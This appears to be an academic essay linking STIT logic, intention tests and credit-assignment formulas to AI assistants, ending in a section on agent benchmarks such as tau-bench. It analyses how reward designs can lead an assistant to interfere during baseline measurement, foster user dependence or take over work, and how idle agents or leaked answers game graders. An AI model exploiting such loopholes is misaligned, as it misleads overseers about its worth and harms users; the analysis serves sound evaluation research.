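*The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (2026) quotes a description of refraining as "an embedding of a non-acting within an acting". Refraining from seeing to it that A differs from seeing to it that A is false, and from merely not seeing to it that A. In Belnap's example, you did not see to it that a sickle moon hung in the sky last night, but you didn't refrain from doing so either, because you had no choice in the matter.

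In the version that considers the moment of choice, the definition means that an agent refrains from seeing to it that A exactly when it doesn't see to it that A but had an option that would have guaranteed A. A crashed assistant has only one option, a condition Belnap compares to being asleep, so it doesn't refrain from anything.

The logic leaves out intentions, so "refrain" has a broader meaning in it than in ordinary use. An assistant that chose to sort files refrains from interrupting if interrupting was one of its options, even if it never considered interrupting. The logic also requires more than one possible future for an agent to have options. A program whose code and inputs completely determine its output has only one possible future, so strictly speaking it never refrains. Anyone who applies the logic to such a program has to count the actions available in the model as its options.

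### The user and the assistant as two choosers

Suppose the user and the assistant choose at the same moment. The user works well or badly, the assistant keeps quiet or interferes, and neither choice limits the other:

| | Assistant keeps quiet | Assistant interferes |
|---|---|---|
| User works well | Satisfied | Not satisfied |
| User works badly | Not satisfied | Not satisfied |

The assistant picks the column and the user picks the row. The logic then gives these results:

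1. Interfering guarantees that the user won't be satisfied, whichever row the user picks. An assistant that interferes sees to it that the user isn't satisfied.
2. Keeping quiet doesn't guarantee satisfaction, because the user might work badly. A quiet assistant doesn't see to it that the user is satisfied.
3. A quiet assistant doesn't guarantee dissatisfaction either, though it could have done so by interfering. It therefore refrains from preventing the user's satisfaction.

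The user is in the same position. A user who works badly is guaranteed to be dissatisfied, but even one who writes an excellent report doesn't see to it by themselves that they are satisfied, because the assistant might interfere.

The user and the assistant jointly see to it that the user is satisfied. Belnap and Perloff (1993), in *In the realm of agents*, define a group's choice as the combination of its members' choices, which here is a single cell of the table. Good work and silence together guarantee satisfaction, and any other cell would have prevented it. Both the user and the assistant are essential, because neither could have guaranteed satisfaction without the other. Belnap and Perloff call this strict joint agency. Their looser sense of joint agency lets one add anyone to the group, such as a colleague on holiday, whom the strict sense excludes as a mere bystander.

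This describes the good afternoon accurately, and it doesn't depend on what was normal. But if forty programs could each have spoiled the afternoon, all forty are essential members of the group, since the others couldn't have guaranteed satisfaction without them. Only programs that had crashed or that the user had muted are excluded. Strict joint agency therefore still counts most of the surplus omissions, and it gives no rule for dividing the credit.

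### When the report is already finished

Now suppose that by four o'clock the user has finished a good report, and only an interruption could spoil their mood. The bottom row of the table disappears. Keeping quiet now guarantees that the user is satisfied, and interfering would still prevent it, so a quiet assistant sees to it that the user is satisfied. The user has nothing left to choose and doesn't see to it at that moment. The assistant has sole agency over the satisfaction because the user has already finished the report.

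Naumov and Tao (2023) distinguish responsibility for what one could have prevented (counterfactual responsibility) from responsibility for what one made unavoidable. *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* (Shi, 2023) studies both kinds when agents act in turn. Its main example is clemency in Montana, where a board either denies a prisoner's petition or recommends it to the governor, who then grants or refuses it. The prisoner goes free only if both agree, just as the user is satisfied only if the work is good and the assistant leaves it alone.

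If the governor grants clemency, that decision removes the last possibility of the prisoner staying in prison. But the governor could not have freed the prisoner without the board. Shi therefore holds an agent responsible for seeing to an outcome only if the agent:

- could guarantee the outcome from the start,
- kept that ability throughout, and
- made the choice that removed the last alternative.

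By this definition, the governor isn't responsible for seeing to the prisoner's release. Likewise, an assistant that keeps quiet at four o'clock isn't responsible for seeing to the user's satisfaction, because at noon it couldn't guarantee that the report would be good. The user isn't responsible for seeing to it either, because they couldn't guarantee that the assistant would keep quiet. Both have counterfactual responsibility for the satisfaction, since each could have prevented it. If the assistant interrupts at four, however, it is responsible for seeing to the user's dissatisfaction, which it could have guaranteed all along.

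Shi also describes a doctor who leaves a critically ill patient unattended for six days and then gives a treatment that is certain to work. The treatment removes the last possibility of death, but the doctor doesn't deserve praise for seeing to the cure, because the patient might have died earlier. An assistant that pesters the user until four and then lets them enjoy the finished report is like this doctor.

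These verdicts depend on when scoring starts. If the designer starts scoring at four o'clock, when the report is already finished, the assistant meets all three of Shi's conditions. Scoring from noon avoids giving the assistant sole credit for the user's satisfaction.

### Holding back for the user's sake

Neither version of stit considers why the assistant kept quiet. The test of intention by Ward and colleagues does. It asks whether another action would have been just as good with the outcome guaranteed, as not watering would have been for Alice if her plants were certain to grow. Formally, the test compares the agent's policy with an alternative:

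expected utility of the actual policy ≤ expected utility of the alternative, with the outcome guaranteed

The guarantee fixes the outcome at the value it would have had under the actual policy. The test also excludes side effects by requiring that guaranteeing anything less would not have been enough. Suppose Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance and destroys Alice's car in the process. If Bob were guaranteed the insurance money, leaving the garage alone would be just as good for him. The guarantee doesn't need to include the destruction of the car, so he didn't intend it.

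The test separates three assistants that all keep quiet while the user works well. The first values the user's satisfaction at 1 point. The second is indifferent to everything its choice affects. The third's only goal is to save computing power, and it loses 0.1 points if it interferes.

| Assistant | Keeps quiet | Interferes | Interferes, satisfaction guaranteed | Intends satisfaction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
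| Considerate | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Power-saving | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 | No |

The considerate assistant keeps quiet only because interfering would prevent the user's satisfaction. The indifferent assistant finds interfering just as good as keeping quiet, even without a guarantee that the user will be satisfied either way, so the user's satisfaction is no part of its reason. For the power-saving assistant, interfering is worse than keeping quiet even with that guarantee. Yet all three silences pass the but-for test, and in stit logic all three assistants refrain from preventing the user's satisfaction.

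Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. Their test therefore adds a condition to causation rather than replacing it. Because the agent's model can be wrong, an assistant that stays silent out of consideration, unaware that the user has muted it, can pass the test even though its silence made no difference to the user's mood. It fails if it knows it can't affect the user's mood.

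Ward and colleagues also offer a version of the test for observers who can't inspect an agent's beliefs. The observer guarantees the outcome and checks whether the agent changes its behaviour. For example, an agent trained on the video game CoinRun had always found the coin at the end of the level. When researchers put a coin in front of it, the agent still ran to the end, so Ward and colleagues conclude that it didn't intend to get the coin.

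This version is harder to apply to silence. Alice stops watering because watering is a chore, but the considerate assistant loses nothing by keeping quiet, so it may do so even when satisfaction is guaranteed. A tester could solve this by offering each assistant 0.05 points for interfering. The considerate assistant would then interfere if satisfaction were guaranteed (1.05 points against 1) and keep quiet otherwise (1 against 0.05). The indifferent assistant would interfere in both cases and the power-saving one in neither, so only the considerate assistant's behaviour would depend on whether satisfaction was guaranteed.

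Telling a language model that an outcome is guaranteed can itself change how the model responds. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Taken naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user how to make explosives. It seems more likely that the extra sentence made the request look dangerous.

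### Guarantee or intention

A rule that gives agents credit for the outcomes they guarantee, and no others, is too strict when other people still have choices to make and too generous when they have finished. Belnap and Perloff accept that people seldom guarantee outcomes, and suggest that an agent can instead see to it that an outcome is highly probable. Suppose a user works well nine times out of ten. An assistant that stays quiet gives them a 90% chance of satisfaction, and one that interferes gives them none. With a beginner who works well three times in ten, staying quiet gives only a 30% chance. The assistant would therefore get credit for restraint with skilled users but not with beginners, who may need the quiet more.

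Guarantee has one advantage over the but-for test when either of two omissions would have been enough for the outcome. *How to Be Responsible for Something Without Causing It* (Sartorio 2004) describes two workers at a chemical plant who can stop an explosion only by pressing separate buttons at the same moment. Each decides to keep reading a magazine, and the plant explodes. Neither could have prevented this alone, and Sartorio argues that neither worker's omission caused the explosion. She still holds both responsible, because otherwise each worker's bad conduct would excuse the other's. She thinks that if one button had jammed, the worker at the other button would be responsible only for not trying.

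The stit analysis matches her view of responsibility in both cases, provided the jammed button was already bound to jam. Each worker's choice guarantees an explosion that was not yet settled if both buttons work, but if one is bound to jam, the explosion is settled whatever the other worker does.

The same structure can arise with good outcomes. Suppose the user has finished a good report and can tolerate one interruption but not two, and two considerate programs both keep quiet. The user would still have been satisfied if only one had interrupted, so neither silence passes the but-for test. Neither program gets credit under the intention test of Ward and colleagues either, because that test requires the silence to have made a difference in the agent's own model. Yet each program's silence was enough to guarantee that the user would be satisfied. If Sartorio's reasoning extends to credit,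 both programs deserve some, since otherwise each would lose credit because the other was also considerate.

Such cases are unusual, though, and in ordinary ones intention is the better guide to praise. It excludes the indifferent and power-saving assistants, which the but-for test and stit both include. Unlike normality, it doesn't favour assistants with a record of interrupting, since an assistant that is considerate every day still passes. But intention isn't enough on its own, because a considerate assistant that doesn't know it is muted would pass even though its silence makes no difference. A sensible rule for praise would therefore require both that the assistant held back for the user's sake and that its silence made a difference, alone or together with the silence of others. Most of the forty programs would fail this rule because they have no concern for the user. If all forty held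 back for the user's sake, all would qualify, and someone would still have to decide how to divide the credit.

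## What an objective of causing good states rewards

People can decide who deserves praise case by case, after the event. But training an assistant requires a number for every session, and the assistant's behaviour shifts towards whatever raises that number. A designer who wants an assistant to cause good states therefore needs a formula for "cause". Most such formulas compare what happened with what would have happened under a baseline, so the assistant's incentives depend on the choice of baseline and on how the designer handles a negative difference.

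### Subtracting a baseline

The simplest formula is the difference reward. Wolpert and Tumer (2011), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, used it to train routers in a simulated computer network. Suppose two routers each have one packet to send. They share a link that costs x³ in total when x packets use it, and each also has a link of its own that costs 2. A single packet on the shared link costs only 1, so each router prefers it. But if both choose it, the total cost is 8, twice what they would have paid on their own links. To make each router take account of the other, the designer pays it as follows:

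difference reward = total reward with the agent's actual action − total reward with the agent's action set to a baseline

Here the total reward is minus the total cost, and the difference reward subtracts what the total reward would have been if the router had sent nothing. If the other packet is already on the shared link, a router that joins it gets −8 − (−1) = −7, and one that uses its own link gets −3 − (−1) = −2. In the simulations, ordinary shortest-path routing cost up to 32% more per packet than routing trained with an estimate of the difference reward.

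For the assistant, on an afternoon when the user's work goes well, the credit depends on the baseline:

| | Satisfaction | Credit if the baseline is interfering | Credit if the baseline is keeping quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps quiet | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Interferes | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Someone who thinks the silence caused the satisfaction will prefer the middle column of credit, and someone who thinks it caused nothing will prefer the last. For training, it makes no difference. Keeping quiet is worth 1 more than interfering in both columns. In general, let R(a) be the reward for an action a, and let B be the reward under the baseline. For any two actions a and a′:

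[R(a) − B] − [R(a′) − B] = R(a) − R(a′)

B cancels when actions are compared, so subtracting it doesn't change their ranking. Wolpert and Tumer's proof relies on the same cancellation and requires only that the agent's action can't affect B. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* points out that any fixed baseline action will do.

What a baseline of zero means for the assistant depends on how the equation is written. Setting I to 0 in S = G × (1 − I) means keeping quiet, but setting Q to 0 in the equivalent equation S = G × Q means interrupting. Switching from the first equation to the second raises the silent assistant's credit from 0 to 1 but doesn't change its incentives.

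Subtracting a baseline reduces the noise in each agent's reward. If every router receives the whole network's reward, a router can hardly detect its own effect among the others', and subtraction removes much of what the others did. Tumer and Wolpert tested this with agents that each decided whether to include one inaccurate measuring device in a set whose errors should cancel out. Agents that shared a single reward had difficulty learning. Agents did best when the baseline was their own average action, and with 1,000 devices their lead over a simple search reached a factor of twenty.

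Researchers now train language models this way. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) pairs a Thinker, which writes reasoning, with a Solver, which reads it and answers. The Thinker's credit is the pair's reward minus the reward the Solver gets when it answers alone. A Thinker that adds nothing gets 0, whereas a shared reward would reward it for the Solver's work. Compared with a shared reward, this credit raised accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark by 1 to 2.2 percentage points for all four models in the main comparison. On another benchmark, AMC23, one model's accuracy fell from 57.5% to 45%. The Solver gets no matching credit, because without it there would be no answer to score. The assistant's user is in a similar position, since without the user there would be no report.

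Measuring an outcome relative to a baseline doesn't make it a better objective. The recommender system in *Hierarchical Contextual Uplift Bandits for Catalog Personalization* (2026) is rewarded for a weighted sum of engagement, revenue, and a proxy for retention, each minus what a fixed baseline selection would have achieved. For any one user, the baseline is a constant, so the reward ranks selections exactly as the raw business metrics would, even if the selections that score highest are bad for that user.

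Other terms in the reward can also undo the benefit. In *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026), a planner writes reasoning that a second model, the executor, uses to solve a problem. The executor's unaided success rate is the same whatever the planner writes, so it doesn't affect how the reward ranks different pieces of reasoning. But one version of the reward adds a score for how good the reasoning looks, without a separate term for how much it helps. The paper proves that this version can rank less helpful reasoning above more helpful reasoning if the less helpful reasoning looks sufficiently better.

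### Sharing credit between a user and four quiet systems

Like Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility, difference rewards can add up to more than there is to share. Suppose the user could have worked badly, and each of four systems could have interrupted. If the baseline is that they did, all five get a credit of 1 for a single satisfied user. Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, always add up to the right total. Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, use them to divide the credit for a result among the successive actions of one agent, but the same formula can divide it among a user and four systems. For any set Z of contributors, let:

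f(Z) = actual outcome − outcome if everyone in Z had followed the baseline

With n contributors in all, the credit of contributor t is a sum over every set Z that leaves t out:

credit of t = Σ [ |Z|! × (n − |Z| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(Z with t added) − f(Z) ]

The fractions describe an average. The contributors are switched to the baseline one after another, and a contributor's credit is how far the outcome falls when that contributor is switched, averaged over all possible orders.

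Suppose the baseline is bad work for the user and interference for the systems. The first switch, by any of the five, takes satisfaction from 1 to 0, and later switches change nothing. Each of the five comes first in a fifth of the orders, so each gets 1/5. If the systems' baseline is restraint instead, switching them changes nothing, because they were not interfering anyway. The user then gets 1 and the systems get 0.

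Depending on the baseline, four programs that did nothing receive either four-fifths of the user's credit or none of it. With forty such programs and interference as the baseline, the user's share would be 1/41. The formula prevents credit from exceeding the outcome, but it doesn't solve the problem of too many omissions, because the choice of baseline still determines whether the inactive programs share the credit.

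The baseline can also be a probability. With one user and one assistant whose baseline is to interfere with probability q, the assistant's share is q/2 and the user's is 1 − q/2. A silent assistant therefore gets 0.45 if q is 0.9, and 0.05 if q is 0.1.

This is an instance of what Li, Lee and Bareinboim call causal normality. If two actions have the same effects, the criterion gives more credit to the one whose worse alternatives are more probable under the baseline. In Halpern and Hitchcock's test, silence loses all credit once interrupting becomes less normal than keeping quiet, whereas under this criterion the credit shrinks gradually.

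The paper's three other criteria are that an action with no effect should get no credit, an action that affected the outcome should get some, and a larger effect should get more under the same baseline. Li, Lee and Bareinboim say that Shapley credit meets all four, but in their proof that every effective action gets some credit, they overlook that effects can cancel out. If the baseline is as likely to help the user as to disturb them, and by the same amount, silence gets 0 credit even though it made a difference either way.

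In their example of DoorKey, a small game in which an agent picks up a key, unlocks a door and walks to a goal in 13 steps, the credit for each step depends heavily on the baseline. Compared with random moves, nearly every step gets similar credit, with a decline after the door. If the baseline instead heads straight for the goal but ignores walls, the steps after the door get almost no credit, because the baseline would have taken them too. The credit goes to fetching the key, opening the door and the moves in the first room that the baseline couldn't match.

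Li, Lee and Bareinboim also tested whether the credit helps an agent learn. In one 100-step task, the first move leads either to a branch where the last move decides the reward or to one where chance does. Without added noise, several older methods did as well as the Shapley method or better. With noise, the Shapley method outperformed them all, because it compares the actual and imagined results under the same random events, so the effects of those events cancel out. This comparison requires a simulator that can return to an earlier state and try another action. A real user's situation can't be rerun, so an assistant's designer would have to rely on a prediction of what the user would have done.

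### Counting only gains

The instruction "cause good states" mentions only good states. Read literally, it gives an assistant credit for the successes it brings about and has nothing to say about the successes it prevents. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, define the two sides separately. Let U measure how well things go for the user, and choose a default action for comparison:

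benefit = average of max(0, U under the action − U under the default)

harm = average of max(0, U under the default − U under the action)

Each comparison is between two possible outcomes for the same person in the same circumstances, and the "max" replaces negative results with 0. The paper proves that expected benefit minus expected harm equals the difference in expected U. This difference is signed credit, which counts losses as well as gains.

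Richens and colleagues' main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Either way, 80% of patients survive. With no treatment as the default, the first has a benefit of 0.3 and a harm of 0, and the second has a benefit of 0.4 and a harm of 0.1. Doctors prefer the first, but an agent that maximised benefit alone would choose the second. Benefit is signed credit plus harm, so maximising it rewards harm as well as signed credit. The paper calls an agent with that kind of preference harm-seeking.

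Both treatments at least save the same number of people. A constructed case shows that counting only gains can favour the action with the worst results of all. On 100 afternoons, a user working alone would succeed on 80. Light help rescues half of the other 20 and spoils nothing. Heavy intervention, in which the assistant rewrites everything, rescues all 20 but spoils half of the 80:

| Action | Successes | Rescued | Spoiled | Gains-only credit | Signed credit |
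|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Light help | 90 | 10 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Heavy intervention | 60 | 20 | 40 | 0.2 | −0.2 |

The numbers are illustrative. An assistant credited only for gains chooses heavy intervention, which leaves the user worse off than having no assistant. The baseline is fixed, but it no longer cancels when the actions are compared, because the "max" discards 40 spoiled afternoons for heavy intervention and none for the others.

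Milder versions of the rule fail too. If each spoiled afternoon subtracts a fraction w of what a rescued one adds, heavy intervention scores 0.2 − 0.4w, which beats the 0.1 for light help whenever w is below 0.25. If losses don't count at all, any action with some chance of a rescue beats doing nothing, no matter how much it spoils, because doing nothing always scores 0 against a default of doing nothing.

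Gains-only credit is also hard to measure. A company that assigned the three actions to users at random would learn their success rates of 80%, 90% and 60%, but not how many afternoons heavy intervention had rescued. In 100 afternoons, a 60% success rate could mean that heavy intervention rescued 20 and spoiled 40, or that it rescued none and spoiled 20. The company couldn't tell which, because nobody can observe the same afternoon both with and without the intervention.

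Koch and Imai (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, prove that data can determine which policy does best under such an objective only if the objective is additive, meaning it is a sum of terms that each depend on the outcome of a single action. This holds even if the choice of action was as good as random. Signed credit is additive, but gains-only credit in general is not, because for an outcome of 0 or 1 it is the outcome under the action multiplied by one minus the outcome under the default. The difficulty disappears if help can never make anyone worse off, but then there are no losses to ignore, so the two kinds of credit are the same.

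### When the assistant's habits set the baseline

If the baseline is the assistant's own past behaviour, the assistant can change how much credit it gets by changing its habits. In another constructed case, the user succeeds on 80% of afternoons if the assistant keeps quiet and on 30% if it interferes. Interference never helps, so on half of all afternoons the user succeeds only if the assistant keeps quiet. The assistant interferes at random with probability p each afternoon, and the baseline is a separate random draw with the same probability.

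The assistant gets gains-only credit when it keeps quiet, the baseline draw interferes, and the afternoon is one that interference would have spoiled. The probabilities are 1 − p, p and 0.5, so:

average gains-only credit = 0.5p(1 − p)

| Interference rate p | User's success rate | Gains-only credit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.045 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.125 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.045 |
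| 1 | 0.30 | 0 |

These figures are again only illustrative. The assistant gets the most reward by interfering every other afternoon, and the user then loses a quarter of all afternoons. An assistant that never interferes gets no more reward than one that always does. McGrath's proposal and the normality test also favour assistants with a record of interrupting, and the formula shows exactly which record is rewarded most.

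Signed credit, by contrast, averages zero at every p, because the user's success and the baseline both average 0.8 − 0.5p. An assistant that compared these averages would have no reason to prefer one habit to another. But if the baseline stays at the current habit while the assistant considers its next action, keeping quiet earns 0.5p on average and interfering earns −0.5(1 − p). Keeping quiet therefore earns 0.5 more whatever p is, so a learning algorithm that treats the baseline as given will make the assistant interfere less and less until it stops.

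The Shapley method works this way when the agent's own policy is the baseline. Li, Lee and Bareinboim prove that their credit gives the same expected learning step as the original reward. They also say that the policy with the highest total credit has the highest reward. That can't be literally true with this baseline, because the total credit then averages zero for every policy. The equivalence holds only if the baseline stays fixed during each step.

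An assistant that plans ahead could gain by interfering while its baseline is being measured. Suppose a company measures the assistant's habits during a trial week of five afternoons and uses them as the baseline from then on. If the assistant interferes on all five, the user has 2.5 fewer successes on average. The assistant then earns 0.5 for each quiet afternoon, or 50 for the next hundred, while an assistant that was quiet during the trial earns nothing. The assistant that interfered behaves perfectly from the second week on, and anyone who looks only at those weeks will find nothing wrong with its incentives. Li, Tian and colleagues state a related condition for their language models. Their credit leaves the direction of learning unbiased if the baseline doesn't depend on what the agent did in the session under comparison.

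### Taking over the user's work

An assistant can also earn credit by replacing the user's success with its own. Suppose the user writes a satisfying report on 80% of afternoons, and the assistant would write one on 70% if it took over. When the assistant takes over and succeeds, its writing is an actual cause of the user's satisfaction under Halpern's definition, even if the user would have succeeded alone, just as Suzy's throw was a cause of the bottle's breaking.

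An assistant whose objective is to be an actual cause of satisfaction thus scores 0.7 on average for taking over. Its score for keeping quiet depends on whether omissions count. If they do, it scores 0.8 and leaves the user alone. If they don't, either because the designer requires production or because silence was normal, it scores 0 and takes over, even though the user is then satisfied less often. Denying an idle assistant credit therefore gives it a reason to intervene, which puts it in the position of Hall's selfish player.

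Signed credit with silence as the baseline avoids this result, because taking over scores 0.7 − 0.8 = −0.1, but it can still go wrong over a longer period. Suppose the user at first succeeds on 80% of afternoons alone and 90% with help, so that helping earns 0.1. After a year of letting the assistant finish every paragraph, the user still succeeds on 90% of afternoons with help but on only 40% without it. Helping now earns 0.5, five times as much, though the user is no more satisfied than before. The assistant couldn't affect the baseline on any single afternoon, but its help over the year lowered the baseline by reducing the user's skill, and this increased its credit.

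The credit stays at 0.1 if the baseline is a user who never had the assistant, which is close to the baseline that Marklund and colleagues use. The pair of language models offers another partial solution. The Thinker's credit would rise if the Solver became worse at answering alone, but the Solver's reward combines the pair's results with the results it gets alone, which discourages that decline.

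### What the remedies cost

A state objective avoids all of these problems. An assistant that earns S no matter who brings it about chooses light help in the case with three actions, never interferes in the case about habits, and doesn't take over from a user who would do better. It also gains nothing by making the user dependent, because satisfaction stays at 90%.

One problem is that a reward for the overall result is a noisy guide to any one agent's contribution, as with the routers, and it rewards idle team members for the work of others. Another problem is that a state objective scores the two treatments equally, since the same number of patients survive. Richens and colleagues prove that this second problem is general. If the user's preferences depend enough on outcomes, any objective defined only by circumstances, actions and outcomes will favour a needlessly harmful action after some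 change in how actions lead to outcomes. This holds even if the agent retrains after the change.

In one example, an assistant manages Alice's investment and earns a reward for high returns minus a penalty for uncertain ones. It could make a trade that is certain to add $10, but it never does, because the trade would leave the market's fluctuations unchanged and the assistant prefers to shrink or cancel the investment. Its objective doesn't distinguish losses the assistant causes from losses that would have happened anyway.

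Signed credit with a fixed baseline leads to the same choices as the state objective, with less noise. Mistakes about the baseline usually don't change those choices. If the designer thinks the user would succeed alone on 70% of afternoons when the true figure is 80%, every action gets an extra 0.1 credit and the ranking stays the same. The mistake matters when the assistant can choose whom to work with. If the designer assumes 70% for everyone, the assistant can earn credit by working with experts and doing nothing.

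Signed credit ranks actions as the state objective does, so it is just as insensitive to harm, and both treatments score 0.3. A designer can give losses more weight than gains. In a model of the drug aripiprazole, Richens and colleagues found that a somewhat lower dose would reduce expected harm by 90% and the drug's effect by only 2%. But extra weight on losses generally makes the objective non-additive, so trial results alone can't determine it. The researchers could calculate the harm only because they had a causal model of how patients respond.

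A baseline that the assistant can't influence removes the reward for encouraging bad habits and making users dependent. The designer could record how well users do before they get the assistant, but that record goes out of date, so the assistant would get credit if users became better writers for other reasons. A comparison group without the assistant stays current, but its members have to go without help, and the assistant must not affect them through colleagues who have it.

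Protecting the baseline also doesn't remove the need to count losses. In the case with three actions, the baseline was fixed, and the worst action still earned the most gains-only credit. In the case about habits, fixing the baseline at silence makes gains-only credit zero for every p, so the assistant has no reason to cultivate a bad habit or to drop one.

None of these remedies gives an assistant a reason to prefer the user's own success to an equally good report that it wrote itself. A designer who cares about the difference has to put it into the reward. Koch and Imai consider a judge who can release a defendant, impose supervision or order detention, and an objective that penalizes choosing a harsher measure when a milder one would also have prevented a crime. An assistant's reward could similarly include a penalty r for stepping in when the user would have succeeded alone. This penalty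 is additive, although it depends on something nobody observes. It ranks actions exactly as a much simpler rule does, which gives 1 for any success and an extra r if the user succeeded without the assistant stepping in.

The size of the bonus r determines how much help the user gets. In the case with three actions, doing nothing scores 0.8(1 + r) and light help scores 0.9, so the two are equal when r is 0.125. The assistant still offers light help if r is smaller than this, but if r is larger it does nothing, and the user loses the ten afternoons that light help would have saved.

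## Tests and audits that have to score inaction

A formula for credit requires a measurement of the outcome, which is hard to get when the agent should do nothing. Developers of AI agents ran into this problem with τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations from 2024. In its airline tasks, a language model plays a customer who wants to book, change or cancel a flight. The agent has the airline's rules, a database of reservations, and tools to read and change the database.

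### An agent that returned nothing

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) ran an agent that only returned empty responses. The grader marked it correct on 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% for an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o that dealt with the customers.

The grader compares the database at the end of the conversation with the one the correct actions would have produced, and for some tasks it also checks for certain text in the agent's messages. Some customers ask for things the rules forbid, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the booking, see that the ticket is non-refundable and decline. Declining leaves the database unchanged, so an agent that never read the request also ends up with the correct database, and it passes if the task requires no particular text.

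The idle agent also looks unusually reliable. One τ-bench measure counts a task as passed only if all k runs succeed. Most agents score lower as k grows, but the idle agent stays at 38%. It passed only 6% of the retail tasks, where fewer requests are impossible. On WebArena, which tests agents on websites, an idle agent passed 4.4% of tasks. The language model used as a judge there accepted an empty reply when the right answer was "N/A".

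### What later versions changed

In *τ²-Bench*, Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) kept the database comparison but let tasks use other criteria as well, such as whether the agent made particular tool calls. They also added phone-support tasks and checked that each one stayed unsolved until every step of the solution had been applied. An idle agent fails all of these phone-support tasks, but only because inaction is not the right answer to any of them.

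Some of the idle agent's marks came from mistakes in the answer key. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) reviewed the airline tasks by hand and corrected the key. Three tasks had an empty key when the agent should have cancelled a booking, changed some flights or booked a new flight, so an idle agent no longer passes them. But in another task, the key required the agent to send a customer a $150 certificate for a delay, although the rules allow this only if the customer changes or cancels the booking. The corrected key contains only lookups, so doing nothing now leaves the database in the right state.

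Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, included many of Amazon's corrections in its 2026 version, *𝜏³-Bench*. That version has more than 75 fixes in all, according to the documentation for EvalScope, an evaluation toolkit. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the airline tasks includes only 26 of the original 50, leaving out those with faulty keys or unclear instructions.

Better answer keys don't stop idle agents from getting credit. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested doing nothing on 146 airline and banking tasks. The reference solution never changes the database in 24 of the airline tasks, and the idle attempt got full marks on 23 of these. The audit probably covers the corrected version of the benchmark, since the banking tasks were introduced with τ³-Bench. There are about 50 airline tasks, so an idle agent would pass nearly half of them, compared with 19 in the original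 version. The criteria added in τ²-Bench could have helped, but these tasks didn't score expected tool calls, and no task counted a model's judgment of the conversation.

### Telling a refusal from an absence

Removing these tasks would stop the idle agent from scoring, but the benchmark would no longer test whether an agent can refuse. Keeping them in a single total hides whether an agent fails at refusing or at acting. Suppose 19 of 50 tasks call for a refusal and 31 for some action. One agent completes all 31 but also grants all 19 improper requests. Another correctly refuses the 19 but completes only 12 of the others. Both score 62%, although they would cause an airline different problems. Reporting a separate score for each group of tasks would show the difference.

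Zhu and colleagues' checklist for benchmark developers includes reporting the score of a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing. Of the ten benchmarks they assessed, only GAIA, a test of general assistants, met this item, by reporting results for a search engine. A do-nothing run is easy to carry out and shows how many marks require no ability. But subtracting its score from the GPT-4o agent's, which gives minus 3 points, doesn't show what the GPT-4o agent was worth. That agent may have earned many of its marks on tasks that required action, all of which the idle agent fails.

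Zhang and colleagues test each grader with several prepared attempts. The grader must pass the reference solution and a correct solution that includes a harmless extra lookup. It must fail an attempt that does nothing, as well as any near-miss that omits one step or gets one value slightly wrong. Graders met all these conditions on 89 of the 146 tasks. On another 33, they rejected the attempt that did nothing but accepted at least one near-miss, and they rejected only 53% of the near-misses on average.

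Zhang and colleagues used only the 89 tasks in their later experiments. That was sensible because they wanted verdicts they could trust, but it excluded every airline task in which the database should stay unchanged. The checklist has a similar drawback because it requires a correct final state complex enough that trivial changes won't produce it, and a proper refusal can't meet that condition if the grader checks only the database.

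To keep such tasks, the grader needs other evidence. Four agents could all leave a non-refundable booking alone:

| Agent | Final database | Looked up the booking? | Same request with a refundable ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | Correct | No | Fails |
| Refuses everyone unseen | Correct | No | Fails |
| Looks up the booking, then refuses everyone | Correct | Yes | Fails |
| Applies the rule | Correct | Yes | Passes |

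Requiring a lookup excludes the first two agents. At present, agents get little direct reward for checking. With Claude Sonnet 4 on the airline tasks, Cuadron and colleagues found that each extra or missing action that changes the database cut the odds of success by 96%, while each extra or missing lookup cut them by 19%. This must be partly because the grader compares databases, which lookups don't change.

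The third agent looks up the booking and ignores what it finds. A second task with the same request but a refundable ticket exposes this. If the benchmark gives credit only when both tasks are right, the idle agent scores 0 on every such pair, and the refusal still counts. The pair also comes closer to separating refraining from merely not acting, because it shows whether the agent's inaction depends on the rule.

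A grader could also read the agent's explanation to the customer, but explanations are easy to fake. Zhang and colleagues point out that an agent can write that it has cancelled a booking when it hasn't, so they rely on the database when it conflicts with the conversation. To score a refusal this way, the database would need to contain a record of it. One of the banking tasks suggests how to do this, because it requires the agent to log that it verified the customer's identity. When Zhang and colleagues deleted only that step from a successful attempt, the official grader failed the attempt, although the customer had given the same details and the agent had filed the same card application. If an airline agent had to log each refusal with the booking and the rule that applied, the correct final database would differ from the starting one, and an agent that did nothing would fail.

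Grading by comparing results can also credit an agent for another program's work. KernelBench tests whether agents can write fast programs for graphics chips. Its grader ran a correct reference program first and left the answer in memory, where the agent's program could have read it and submitted it as its own. Zhu and colleagues recommend clearing leftover data between runs and keeping correct answers out of the agent's reach. A do-nothing run isn't designed to find this flaw, because the agent does act, even though it doesn't do the work itself.

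### Audits that look for missing actions

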